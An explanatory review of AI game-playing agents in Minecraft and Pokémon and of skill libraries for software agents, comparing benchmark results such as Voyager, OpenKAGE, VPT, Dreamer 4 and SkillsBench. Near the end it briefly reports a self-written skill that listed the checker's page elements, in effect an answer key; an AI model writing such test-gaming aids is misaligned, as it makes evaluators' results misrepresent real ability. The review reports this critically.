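| Method | Deaths per agent | Made diamond tools | Obtained obsidian | Entered the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, rebuilt | 228.9 | 1 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain planner | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
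| Echo, rebuilt | 73.6 | 26 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |

OpenKAGE was the only method to get past diamond tools. Agents normally need a diamond pickaxe, an iron bucket, water and lava to make and mine obsidian, and working beside lava is dangerous. But the numbers are small, and the four agents that entered the Nether came from three of the ten runs.

### The rebuilt Voyager

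The worst result in the table belongs to the most famous agent, but it is not the agent that Wang and colleagues tested. Yuan and colleagues kept the automatic curriculum, the four rounds of code-writing, the critic, the skill library and the warm-up schedule. They made several other changes:

- They removed the supplied routines, so the agent had to write its own code for finding, reaching and mining a block.
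- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did every job that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had shared.
- The overall goal became to survive, explore and build.
- They left out the question-and-answer step that could draw on a wiki.
- Voyager's code fixes the first task in advance. Without the routines, the agent could fail this task repeatedly, so the curriculum took over after five failures.

Yuan and colleagues removed the routines to see whether agents could learn such procedures for themselves. That is a fair choice for their question, but as they acknowledge, we can't infer from the result how the original Voyager would do with a 2026 base model.

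The rebuilt agent had ample attempts, executing about 67 steps per game day, or roughly 2,000 per run, over twelve times Voyager's 160 iterations. In most runs, all three agents had iron tools by the second or third day. They then made no further progress for four weeks, and 88% of their deaths happened in the same way and near the same place as an earlier one.

The missing routines can't be the whole explanation, because the rebuilt Echo wrote and checked its programs with the same code as the rebuilt Voyager and still got 26 agents to diamond tools. The two must have differed in how they chose tasks or used their memory. In early tests, Echo got stuck swapping one material for another at the same level, so Yuan and colleagues required each new task to go beyond the success it was based on. This rule may account for much of the gap, since they describe nothing similar that pushed Voyager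 up the tech tree.

The plain planner also had an advantage over the original Voyager design because it kept the whole day's conversation in its prompt, whereas the original Voyager started a new prompt every round. If the rebuilt Voyager also started a new prompt every round, its prompt included only the latest failed program, while the planner's included all those from that day.

In this world, with this base model and only basic commands, a model that planned its own day did better than one that followed Voyager's procedure. The procedure may have made up for weaknesses in GPT-4 that newer models don't have.

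### How much the stored knowledge helped

Yuan and colleagues also removed or changed parts of OpenKAGE, again with ten runs for each version:

| Version | Deaths per agent | Made diamond tools | Obtained obsidian | Entered the Nether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16.2 | 24 of 30 | 6 | 4 |
| No sharing between agents | 17.4 | 21 of 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Lessons shared without merging | 17.6 | 14 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
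| Search without following links | 15.6 | 12 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| No private memories | 11.6 | 19 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Private memories only | 14.5 | 15 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| No stored knowledge | 27.9 | 16 of 30 | 0 | 0 |

The clearest effect is on survival. Every version that stored something died far less often than the plain planner in the last row. Agents with only private, diary-like memories died about half as often as the plain planners, but no more of them reached diamond tools.

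Sharing raw lessons may have done harm, as fewer agents made diamond tools when they shared them than when they shared nothing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that when records aren't merged, the useful rule is hard to find among many accounts of the same failure. Two agents had the complete procedure for making obsidian in their records and followed it for days without success. But results varied widely between runs, and ten runs per version are too few to rank the components with confidence.

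No version removed the skills and kept the written lessons. The experiments therefore don't show what the skill library contributed by itself.

The full system also used more computation than the plain planner. It processed about 4.2 times as much text, and a run took 12.1 hours instead of 7.6. The game paused while the models ran, so the extra processing used up no game time. A plain planner with the same amount of computation might have narrowed the gap.

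The comparison looks different again with other base models:

| Base model | Diamond tools, plain planner | Diamond tools, OpenKAGE | Deaths per agent, plain planner | Deaths per agent, OpenKAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 27.9 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 33.4 | 28.6 |
| hy4-preview | 29 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 47.0 | 15.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 64.9 | 42.1 |

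Across the four models, 81 of 120 plain planners made diamond tools, compared with 75 of 120 OpenKAGE agents. With hy4-preview, almost every planner made them without stored knowledge, and adding the knowledge cut the number by more than half. OpenKAGE also cut deaths by two thirds on that model, so its lessons may have made the agents too cautious. In the hy4-preview run with the fewest deaths, no agent made anything better than iron tools.

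However, some OpenKAGE agents obtained obsidian with each of the four models, while none of the 120 planners did. Making obsidian usually takes several days of preparation, and a planner that starts the day without a record of yesterday's goal or the location of its chests would struggle to do that. Stored knowledge seems to have helped most with long projects and recurring dangers, while a good base model could often get diamond tools without it.

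### Passing knowledge to another model

Voyager's skills had helped AutoGPT, but both agents relied on GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues tested whether knowledge could also move between base models. They ran six new groups on GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model. Three started with the shared graph and skills from one finished DeepSeek group, and three started with nothing.

Seven of the nine agents with the inherited knowledge found diamonds, compared with three of nine without it. Deaths fell from 25.7 to 19.7 per agent, and one agent obtained obsidian. No group that started from nothing obtained obsidian within 30 days, even with eight agents. One group of three that played for 60 days obtained it on day 54.

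However, all of these groups played in the same world as the group that had collected the knowledge. The agents had instructions to leave coordinates out of shared lessons, but nobody checked whether they did. Some of the benefit could therefore come from knowing where things were in that world. Wang and colleagues had ruled this out for Voyager by testing its skills in a new world.

### Experience of failure

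The original Echo experiments suggest that reusing successes helps. Li and colleagues describe each stored success in five ways, including what an object is for and how it changes. In their example, an agent that has made a wooden pickaxe finds that planks and stone both serve as tool materials, and works out how to make a stone pickaxe. They report that Echo unlocked items 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as four earlier agents, including Voyager. It started slowly because it needed some successes before it could draw analogies. By episode 30 it succeeded in about 45% of tasks, compared with 18% for their version of Voyager.

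A model that already knows Minecraft's recipes, including the one for a stone pickaxe, should gain little from such an analogy. It can learn more from its failures, which depend on the particular agent as well as the game. *MineEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that stores skills, which record what worked, and "remedies", which record what went wrong and how to respond. If the agent keeps moving near a block without collecting anything, for example, a remedy may be to clear the way or take another route. To avoid generalizing from a single accident, the scaffold creates a remedy only after repeated failures or when the agent has stopped making progress.

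The tests used 70 tasks and five base models as planners. The table gives success rates on the harder tasks, which involve iron, redstone, diamonds and armour. DEPS revises its plan as it goes but, unlike the other three agents, keeps no experience between tasks.

| Base model | DEPS | JARVIS-1 | Optimus-1 | MineEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 8.8% | 21.8% | 27.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 9.7% | 22.6% | 27.2% | 34.1% |
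| Gemini-3-Flash | 10.1% | 23.0% | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 9.7% | 23.6% | 29.9% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.9% | 25.1% | 31.4% | 40.2% |

MineEvolve's lead over DEPS grows slightly with better models, from 23 percentage points with GLM-4.7 to 28 with GPT-5.5, which suggests that better models don't make stored experience unnecessary. The two agents differ in more than memory, so not all of the lead comes from stored experience. But in a separate test on held-out tasks, MineEvolve also improved as it accumulated more experience, up to 400 episodes.

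Remedies alone worked better than skills alone in all four groups of harder tasks. This supports Tang and colleagues' point that a library of successes leaves out much of what an agent can learn. The detail of the record also mattered, as the agent's success rate with Qwen3.5-Plus fell from 37.1% to 27.1% when it noted only whether it had succeeded or failed.

All four agents in the table used the same older model, STEVE-1, to carry out the planner's instructions, which probably explains why changing the planner made so little difference. Even a planner with every recipe can lack information about where STEVE-1 tends to get stuck, because no guide to Minecraft covers that. The Gemini team's warning about Mineflayer's crafting command was useful because it supplied similar information.

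## What changes when an agent must read the screen and press the keys?

Voyager could get a log with one line of code, `mineBlock(bot, "oak_log", 1)`. Mineflayer supplied the tree's exact position and a route to it, and the routine did the chopping. A person at a keyboard has much more to do:

1. Turn the view with the mouse until a tree appears, and recognise it as a tree.
2. Hold the forward key and steer around water and holes, jumping where the ground rises.
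3. Stop within reach of the trunk and aim the crosshair at it.
4. Hold the attack button for about three seconds without letting the crosshair drift.
5. Walk over the dropped log to pick it up.

Minecraft updates 20 times a second, so step 4 alone takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) put the chance of a random player doing this at $(1/2)^{60}$, or less than one in a billion billion.

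Crafting is also a single call in Mineflayer, but a player using a mouse has to open a grid and drag each ingredient into the right slot. Experienced players take a median of 50 seconds, or about 970 actions, to make their first crafting table. Diamond tools can take them more than 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions. The Gemini agents that killed the dragon made far fewer decisions, because each of their programs typically ran for about half a minute, enough time for a player at the keyboard to take some 600 actions.

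### Copying people on video

The VPT agent contains no language model. It is a neural network that takes in images of the game and puts out key presses and mouse movements. The web has plenty of Minecraft videos to learn from, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first had to recover that information:

1. Paid players recorded their screens together with every key press and mouse movement.
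2. On 1,962 hours of these recordings, the team trained a labelling model to infer each action from the images before and after it.
3. The team found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and kept about 70,000, leaving out other game modes and pictures with logos or a player's face on top.
4. The labelling model inferred the actions in these videos.
5. A larger network learned to predict the same actions from past images alone.

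Labelling is easier than playing because the labelling model can look ahead. If a block cracks and disappears, the player was holding the attack button. The model got 90.6% of key presses right on recordings it had not trained on, and later tests suggested that about 100 hours of recordings would have been enough. The playing network has to guess what a person would do next. Its training minimised

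$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the inferred action $a_t$ after seeing the images $o_1$ to $o_t$.

The resulting agent chopped trees, swam and hunted animals, but it made only about one crafting table every five hours, while the paid players made more than five an hour. Baker and colleagues then trained the network further on videos of the first minutes of a game, and finally by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. In this last stage it played about 1.3 million games of up to ten minutes each, or more than 20 years of play.

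After this practice, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for experienced players with the same goal and time limit. It did worse than the players only on the last step, making a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games compared with their 12%.

The network needed both the videos and the practice. When it started practising with random weights, it never learned to collect logs reliably. When it was first trained on the videos, it still stalled without a way to preserve what it had learned, because it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while it was still getting better at chopping trees. Baker and colleagues solved this by penalising the network for moving too far from its original behaviour. Voyager avoided such forgetting by keeping its skills in files, but with frozen weights it could never have improved its aim.

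### Practising inside a learned model

DreamerV3 learned without videos or any other human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, and Nature published a later version in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. The agent's three networks train together while it plays. A world model compresses each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code and reward from the agent's action. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow.

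The actor and critic learn from imagined play. Starting from a remembered moment, the world model predicts what would happen over the next 16 steps if the actor made the choices. The actor then shifts towards actions with a higher return:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $r_t$ is the predicted reward and $v_t$ is the critic's estimate. $c_t$ is 0 if the game has ended and 1 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the critic's estimate and the imagined steps. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.997, so later rewards count for less.

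Sixteen steps cover less than a second of Minecraft, so the agent relies on the critic to estimate the value of later rewards. Even with the critic, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value. The agent could hardly have worked towards a diamond 20 minutes away without smaller rewards for the other items in the 12-item sequence. Nobody showed it how to play, but people had again written the tech tree into the rewards.

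Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed. The other algorithms they tested got no further than an iron pickaxe. This result counts agents that found a diamond at some point in training, so it doesn't measure how often a trained agent would find one in a new game.

The controls were also easier than VPT's. DreamerV3 used the MineRL competition's controls, where crafting takes one command. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that samples a new action at every step rarely holds a button for long. This removed most of the difficulty that had stopped VPT's randomly initialized agent at the first tree.

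Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went back to the full mouse and keyboard but took away practice in the game. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned only from recordings that OpenAI's paid players had made for VPT. The authors had robots in mind, since letting a half-trained robot practise can be slow and dangerous. Training had three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's actions.
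2. The team extended this model to predict what a person would do in each of 20 tasks, and whether the task had succeeded.
3. The agent practised the tasks by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

A person could play in the world model and complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a small wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's context covered only the previous 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

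Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft, with a prepared list of tasks to lead it towards a diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%.

The Dreamer 4 researchers also trained an agent based on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on a large amount of text and images. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games, more often than a network trained from scratch on the same recordings but much less often than Dreamer 4. General knowledge had taken Voyager most of the way to an iron pickaxe, but for an agent using a mouse and keyboard, it helped less than a good model of how the game looks and responds.

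| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play used in training | 1,962 hours with recorded actions, about 70,000 hours of video | None | 2,541 hours with recorded actions |
| Practice in the game | More than 20 years | About 58 days | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Hardware | 720 graphics processors for 9 days, before any practice | 1 graphics processor for 9 days | 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips |
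| Diamonds | Almost 20% of ten-minute games | Every trained agent, at least once | 0.7% of one-hour games |

The diamond figures can't be used to rank the agents, because each agent had a different handicap. Hafner and colleagues also say that Dreamer 4 beat VPT with 100 times less data, but they count all 270,000 hours of VPT's video before filtering. VPT trained on only 70,000 of those hours, which makes the ratio about 28. The version of VPT in this comparison had also not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

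### Pokémon with and without a map

These three agents learned Minecraft's controls through special training. Pokémon shows how general-purpose language models cope with a screen. In the original games, Red and Blue, the player walks through towns and caves on a grid, solves puzzles, and wins eight badges in turn-based battles before facing the final opponents. The player needs only a few buttons and rarely has to hurry.

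David Hershey of Anthropic started the stream Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025. Independent developers then built similar streams for GPT and Gemini models, later with some support from the companies, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence* (2026). Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* reported at the time that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed to finish Pokémon Red in several runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 406 hours, and GPT-5 finished a game later that year in 6,470 steps.

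The results are hard to compare because the developers gave the models different amounts of help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received text from the game's memory, a navigation tool and an overlay on the picture. Gemini had a small map, data on walkable squares, and separate helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. *Claude Plays Pokémon: Opus 4.5 Follow-Up* describes the set-ups for other companies' models as significantly more helpful than Claude's.

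*A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), a LessWrong post that Julian Bradshaw edited, reports that Gemini won Pokémon Blue in early 2026 without the map, the walkability data or the ready-made helpers. The model could still write Python programs to plan its routes, so it made some of the missing help itself, much as the Gemini team in Minecraft wrote its own helper functions.

Claude kept getting stuck. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, largely because it ignored a key card on the floor, and another 112,000 in a mansion with switches and barriers. Opus 4.6 needed only about 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road, the last cave, where a player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor to get through. But it then stayed there for months.

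*A Year Late* attributes this to poor vision, but a viewer disagrees in the comments. The viewer says Opus 4.6 often noticed that a switch looked different from the floor, then dismissed it as an item or a decoration. The viewer also says it once wrote down what switches look like but deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the viewer is right, better vision alone would not have been enough.

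Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished Red in May 2026. Hershey had added tools for enlarging parts of the screen and saving screenshots, though the model could see the switches without enlarging them. The model could also press more buttons in a single step, so its step count isn't directly comparable with those of earlier models. It also had some luck. Earlier versions had used an item to escape from caves and lost their progress on the puzzles each time, but Opus 4.7 threw that item away.

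A month later, Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a 2004 remake, using only screenshots, with no map, navigation aid or data from the game's memory. Anthropic did not publish how many attempts or steps this took.

The blogger qingze tested the first part of this claim in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. In a single attempt, it won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40. This makes Anthropic's claim more plausible, though the hardest mazes come later in the game.

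The model's reasoning also showed that, as with Voyager, much of its plan came from training data. It was prompted not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but 141 turns before it received a parcel to deliver, it had already written down which town to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. Unlike Voyager, though, it had to find its own way from the screen images.

The game most likely stood still while the model was thinking, so the run probably did not test speed. qingze describes the game as running in real time, but the game clock advanced by only about 19 minutes in a session of 6 hours and 45 minutes. The prompt also stated that the game advances only when the model acts.

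Another run from 2026 instead removed the screen. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, which is not a language model and picks its moves from a list of options, finished Red in under a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it when it got stuck. In another developer's first version, Jev pressed the buttons directly and never left the starting town. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, but the gap in results is large. Jev also appears to have selected the actions in Malde's Minecraft project, one of the two hobbyist projects that killed the dragon.

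### Where screen-based agents stand

Agents that play through code, from Voyager to the Gemini team, previewed planning and programming, but only the easier part of recovering from mistakes, because they usually received an error message or a report when a program failed. An agent that plays from the screen first has to notice that something went wrong. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got no signal when its character walked into a tree, and had to work out its position again after every move.

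A mistake of this kind can last a long time once an agent writes it in its notes. In one of qingze's early tests, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and relied on the note for more than 1,800 turns, whatever the screen showed. A Mineflayer program could have compared the player's coordinates before and after a step.

Code-based agents left perception and fine control almost untested. Pokémon now provides evidence on perception. In 2025, models needed overlays and data from the game's memory, but by mid-2026 at least one could apparently finish a game without them. The evidence for that is one company's announcement and a partial replication, on a game the model knew well.

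Pokémon is a weak test of fine control, because the character moves one square at a time. Fable 5 took about 12 seconds per turn in qingze's run. Minecraft would update 240 times in that time. A monster could easily kill a player who stood still that long, so a language model at that speed can't steer the player key by key.

Developers can get around this by having the language model plan while a smaller trained network presses the keys. MineEvolve uses STEVE-1 as the smaller network and still fails at most of the harder tasks. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 also plays many 3D games from the screen.

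In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues wrote that playing Minecraft from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder" than playing through Mineflayer. They list no dragon kill by an agent playing from pixels, and getting diamonds is still hard for such agents.

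## Do skill libraries help agents outside games?

Agents that work with websites, documents and code also repeat procedures, and developers soon gave them skill libraries like Voyager's. In tests from 2026, skills prepared by people helped most agents with specialised work. Skills that agents write for themselves can save a lot of computation on repetitive tasks, but in several experiments agents did worse with them than with no skills at all.

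### From programs to folders

An agent can build a library by skill induction, in which a language model turns the record of a finished task into a reusable procedure. Two early systems did this for websites. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Agent Workflow Memory stored its procedures as text, while agent skill induction (ASI) stored them as code, as Voyager did. All three systems wrote each skill from a whole task.

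Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a skill format that people can easily write by hand. Each skill is a folder with one required file, which contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. One example folder in Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* has notes on the company's brand and slide decks, plus a script for applying a template.

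| | Voyager's library | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes a skill | GPT-4, after completing a task | Often people, such as analysts or engineers, but models can too |
| What it contains | One JavaScript program | Written instructions, sometimes with scripts and documents |
| How the agent retrieves it | The scaffold puts the five closest programs into the prompt | The agent sees names and descriptions, then opens what it needs |
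| Who checks it | GPT-4, once, from the player's inventory | The author or user; the format requires no test |

Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. Within two days, OpenAI added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex. Willison (2025), a developer who blogs about language models, listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the format's early supporters.

The number of skills then grew quickly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million in a collection that had held 37,000 in January 2026, though the total includes copies of the same skill from different sources. A typical skill is short, at about 1,800 tokens, and 60% of skills consist of a single file. The paper gave them an average quality score of only 6.2 out of 12.

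### Written by people or by the model

SkillsBench has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist at least an hour. Li and colleagues tested 18 model-scaffold pairings. Each pairing attempted every task three times without skills and three times with skills that people had prepared. The agent had to work out which skill to use, and a program checked the result.

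The prepared skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 pairings improved. In one task, agents had to find which river stations in US data were at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised a statistical method and succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. The skill specified the probability distribution that US government scientists use for floods and the functions for fitting it, and success rose to 68.5%.

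Most users will probably gain less than 16.6 points, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and used skills with quality scores in the top quarter.

They also tested whether three of the pairings could write their own skills. In one session, the agent looked at the task and wrote skills for it, with help from a skill that Anthropic provides for writing skills. In a second session, the agent attempted the task with only those skills.

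| Scaffold and model | No skills | Skills written by the model | Skills prepared by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with no skills. But this is a poor test of a library like Voyager's, because the prompt told the agent not to solve the task in the first session. Voyager saved a program only after running it, whereas these agents mostly had to rely on what their models already knew.

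The quality of the skills explains only part of the drop in performance. In one Claude Code task, the agent spent the whole attempt writing the skill. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. Unopened skills can't easily explain why an agent does worse than it would without them, so some of the drop remains unexplained.

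The result has also changed between editions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that the first edition found a similar benefit from prepared skills, 16.2 points, but a loss of only 1.3 points from self-written ones. We can't read the current edition's larger loss as a trend, because the two editions used different models and partly different tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found 79 in both, some of them altered.

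### Learning from attempts

In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models a better chance to learn. The benchmark has 20 tasks with 100 variants in total, such as filling in the same court form with different details. A model wrote skills after seeing one variant of a task, and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used them on all the variants.

Six models wrote skills by four methods. The table gives the average success rate for each method.

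| Source of the skills | Success |
|---|---|
| No skills | 10.2% |
| Model writes them once | 30.4% |
| Model tries the task, then revises them | 31.1% |
| Model tries the task, then asks a teacher | 27.5% |
| Model follows Anthropic's skill-writing procedure | 27.3% |
| People | 74.5% |

Here, self-written skills roughly tripled the success rate, although 17 of the 20 tasks came from SkillsBench. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill, so a bad skill could do little harm. They also required at least one success with a human-written skill on each variant, which favours the last row of the table. The gap between 31% and 74.5% is still large.

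On the few "utilities" tasks, which involve organising files and simulating temperatures, self-written skills did hurt performance. The agent succeeded in 16.7% of cases without skills, and all four methods lowered that rate, one of them to 4.2%.

Zhong and colleagues also continued the revisions for four rounds on office tasks. Success rose once and then fell sharply when the model revised its skills from its own attempts, but rose steadily when it had a teacher. This suggests a model needs outside information to keep improving a skill, but the teacher in this experiment could read the human-written skills. In the main experiment, which had fewer rounds, asking the teacher was no better on average than writing the skills once.

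*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) describes a test of whether a skill library keeps getting more useful as it grows, which twenty separate tasks can't show. The test has five sequences of 100 subtasks. Researchers compare an agent that carries its skills through a sequence with one that does every subtask independently.

### When a library pays

A skill library can also be worthwhile if it only makes the agent cheaper to run. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 126 tasks that repeat the same steps for several items, such as compiling an encyclopedia entry for each of several dog breeds. Once an agent found a sequence of tool calls that worked, it could save the sequence as a function and call it for the next item.

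| Model | Tasks completed, without and with saved skills | Tokens per task, without and with | Cost per task, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 109 and 114 of 126 | 1.23 million and 0.26 million | $1.77 and $0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 119 and 121 | 1.36 million and 0.40 million | $1.08 and $0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 108 and 116 | 0.66 million and 0.30 million | $0.59 and $0.30 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 117 and 119 | 0.42 million and 0.38 million | $0.04 and $0.04 |

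Most of the saving comes from keeping intermediate results out of the prompt. Without a saved function, the model has to read the output of every tool call and copy the relevant parts into the next one.

Chen and colleagues designed the tasks to reward reuse. For less repetitive work, the answer depends on how often the agent will use a skill. Suppose a job costs $c_0$ tokens by hand and $c_1$ with a skill. Finding and reading the skill costs $r$, and writing and testing it cost $w$. If the skill works in a share $p$ of its uses and the agent otherwise redoes the job by hand, the average saving per use is $p\,c_0 - c_1 - r$. The skill pays for itself after

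$$n = \frac{w}{p\,c_0 - c_1 - r}$$

uses. Take made-up but plausible numbers: 50,000 tokens by hand, 8,000 with the skill, 2,000 to retrieve it and 90,000 to write it. A skill that always works saves 40,000 tokens per use and pays for itself on the third use. If it fails one time in four, it pays on the fourth. If it works only one time in five, it never pays, because the failed attempts use up the whole saving.

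This matters because agents don't reuse most skills very often. In SkillCraft, they called each saved skill between 3.2 and 4.8 times on average, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 called each of its skills an average of 3.8 times, and 84% of the calls worked. With the example's figures, that would save about 17%. GPT-5.2 actually saved 79%, so its skills must have taken much less to write, relative to the work they replaced, than the example's skill.

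Skills the agent doesn't use can also add tokens. Loading a full library of 150 skills of typical length would add 270,000 tokens to every task. Loading only a name and description for each skill, at about 50 tokens each, would add 7,500. That is acceptable for a long task, but on a short one it could be more than the library saves.

### What carries over to other tasks

Skills in SkillCraft transferred well between similar tasks. When Gemini 3 Pro started the hardest tasks with skills from easier versions of them, it completed 19 of 21 instead of 16. Feng and colleagues tested 11 models on a harder kind of transfer, between different tasks in the same set of applications. Their 809 tasks involved everyday apps, office documents and scientific data.

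One version of the agent wrote one skill from each task, and the other divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill from each. For example, a task might be to find last month's electricity bill and email it to a flatmate, with searching the inbox as one subtask. Each version stored its skills as either text or code. The table gives average success rates.

| Skills written from | No skills | Text | Code |
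|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

On average, whole-task skills made the agent worse and subtask skills helped a little, but the results differed widely between models. On the everyday apps, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 27.3% to 1.0% with whole-task code. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 68.3% to 77.5% with subtask code, which worked better for it than text.

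By this classification, Voyager used the worst combination, code written from whole tasks. But its tasks were as small as smelting five pieces of iron, so its skills were closer in size to Feng and colleagues' subtask skills. Voyager also saved only programs that had passed its critic, while Feng and colleagues' agents also wrote skills from unsolved tasks.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a useful skill has to match some task closely while staying relevant to many others. They start from $c_j$, the similarity between a skill's embedding and that of task $j$. Specificity is the probability that the skill's best match is at least as close as two random tasks, $t_i$ and $t_k$, are to each other:

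$$\text{specificity} = \Pr\big[\max_j c_j \ge \cos(t_i,t_k)\big]$$

Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance spreads over all $N$ tasks:

$$\text{abstractness} = \frac{\exp H\big(\text{softmax}(c/0.1)\big)}{N}$$

The softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy $H$ is highest when the shares are equal. A skill that mentions one particular electricity bill would score low on abstractness, while one that contains only general advice to work carefully would probably score low on specificity.

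The product of the two scores predicted success better than either score alone. Among agents with subtask skills, success rose from 22.8% on tasks where they retrieved the lowest-scoring skills to 31.0% on tasks with the highest-scoring ones. Feng and colleagues also split a library into low-scoring and high-scoring halves and reran the same tasks with each. The agents did better with the high-scoring half, so the score does not merely reflect how easy the tasks are.

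### What goes wrong, and what newer systems do about it

A library can preserve a mistake. In one SkillsBench task, the agent has to work out the mass of a scanned object. A self-written skill stated with confidence that the scan used millimetres and converted the units accordingly. Both runs that used it followed the instruction without question, and their answers were wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The task was ambiguous, and Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept millimetres too.)

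SkillCraft rejects functions that contain syntax errors, and it reports failed runs in detail so that the model can repair the function. It also rejects a function if more than half of its output is empty, zero or "unknown". None of these checks would catch a plausible but wrong conversion. *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule in SkillOpt, which keeps an edit to a skill only if the agent then does better on tasks that played no part in the edit. This rule can catch plausible mistakes, but it requires tasks with reliable checks.

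An agent may also ignore a good skill or never find it, though Li and colleagues found that this was rarely the main problem with prepared skills. In SkillLearnBench, the agent used only 60% of the skills that models had written with a teacher's help. It used 84% of those written using Anthropic's procedure, but these had the lowest average success, so getting an agent to open a skill is not enough. The usual remedy for poor retrieval is a description that states what the skill does and when to use it.

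Some skills are too specific to reuse. In SkillsBench, the best result for a self-written skill came from one that listed the page elements the checker would examine, which made it an answer key for that task. Writing skills from subtasks makes them easier to reuse, as does replacing fixed values with inputs, which OpenKAGE did in Minecraft.

But a skill can also become too vague. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 three variants of each office task before it wrote its skills, success fell from 56.7% to 23.3%. They think the model left out useful details so that its skills would cover all three. In their main experiment, skills worked about as well on new variants as on the one the model had seen, so missing steps were a bigger problem than excessive detail.

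Irrelevant skills use up tokens and can distract the model. Feng and colleagues' agents received five full skills at every search, even if none fitted the task. Agent Skills reduces this problem by showing descriptions first. In SkillsBench, tasks with one to three prepared skills gained 18 or 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. The two groups contained different tasks, so the number of skills may not have caused the difference.

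Even a correct and relevant skill can make an agent less likely to succeed. Prepared skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, though never by more than 7.4 points. Some led the agent through a complicated procedure when a simple script would have worked, and others required software that it couldn't debug. Li and colleagues recommend that skill writers state when a skill does not apply and include a simpler alternative.

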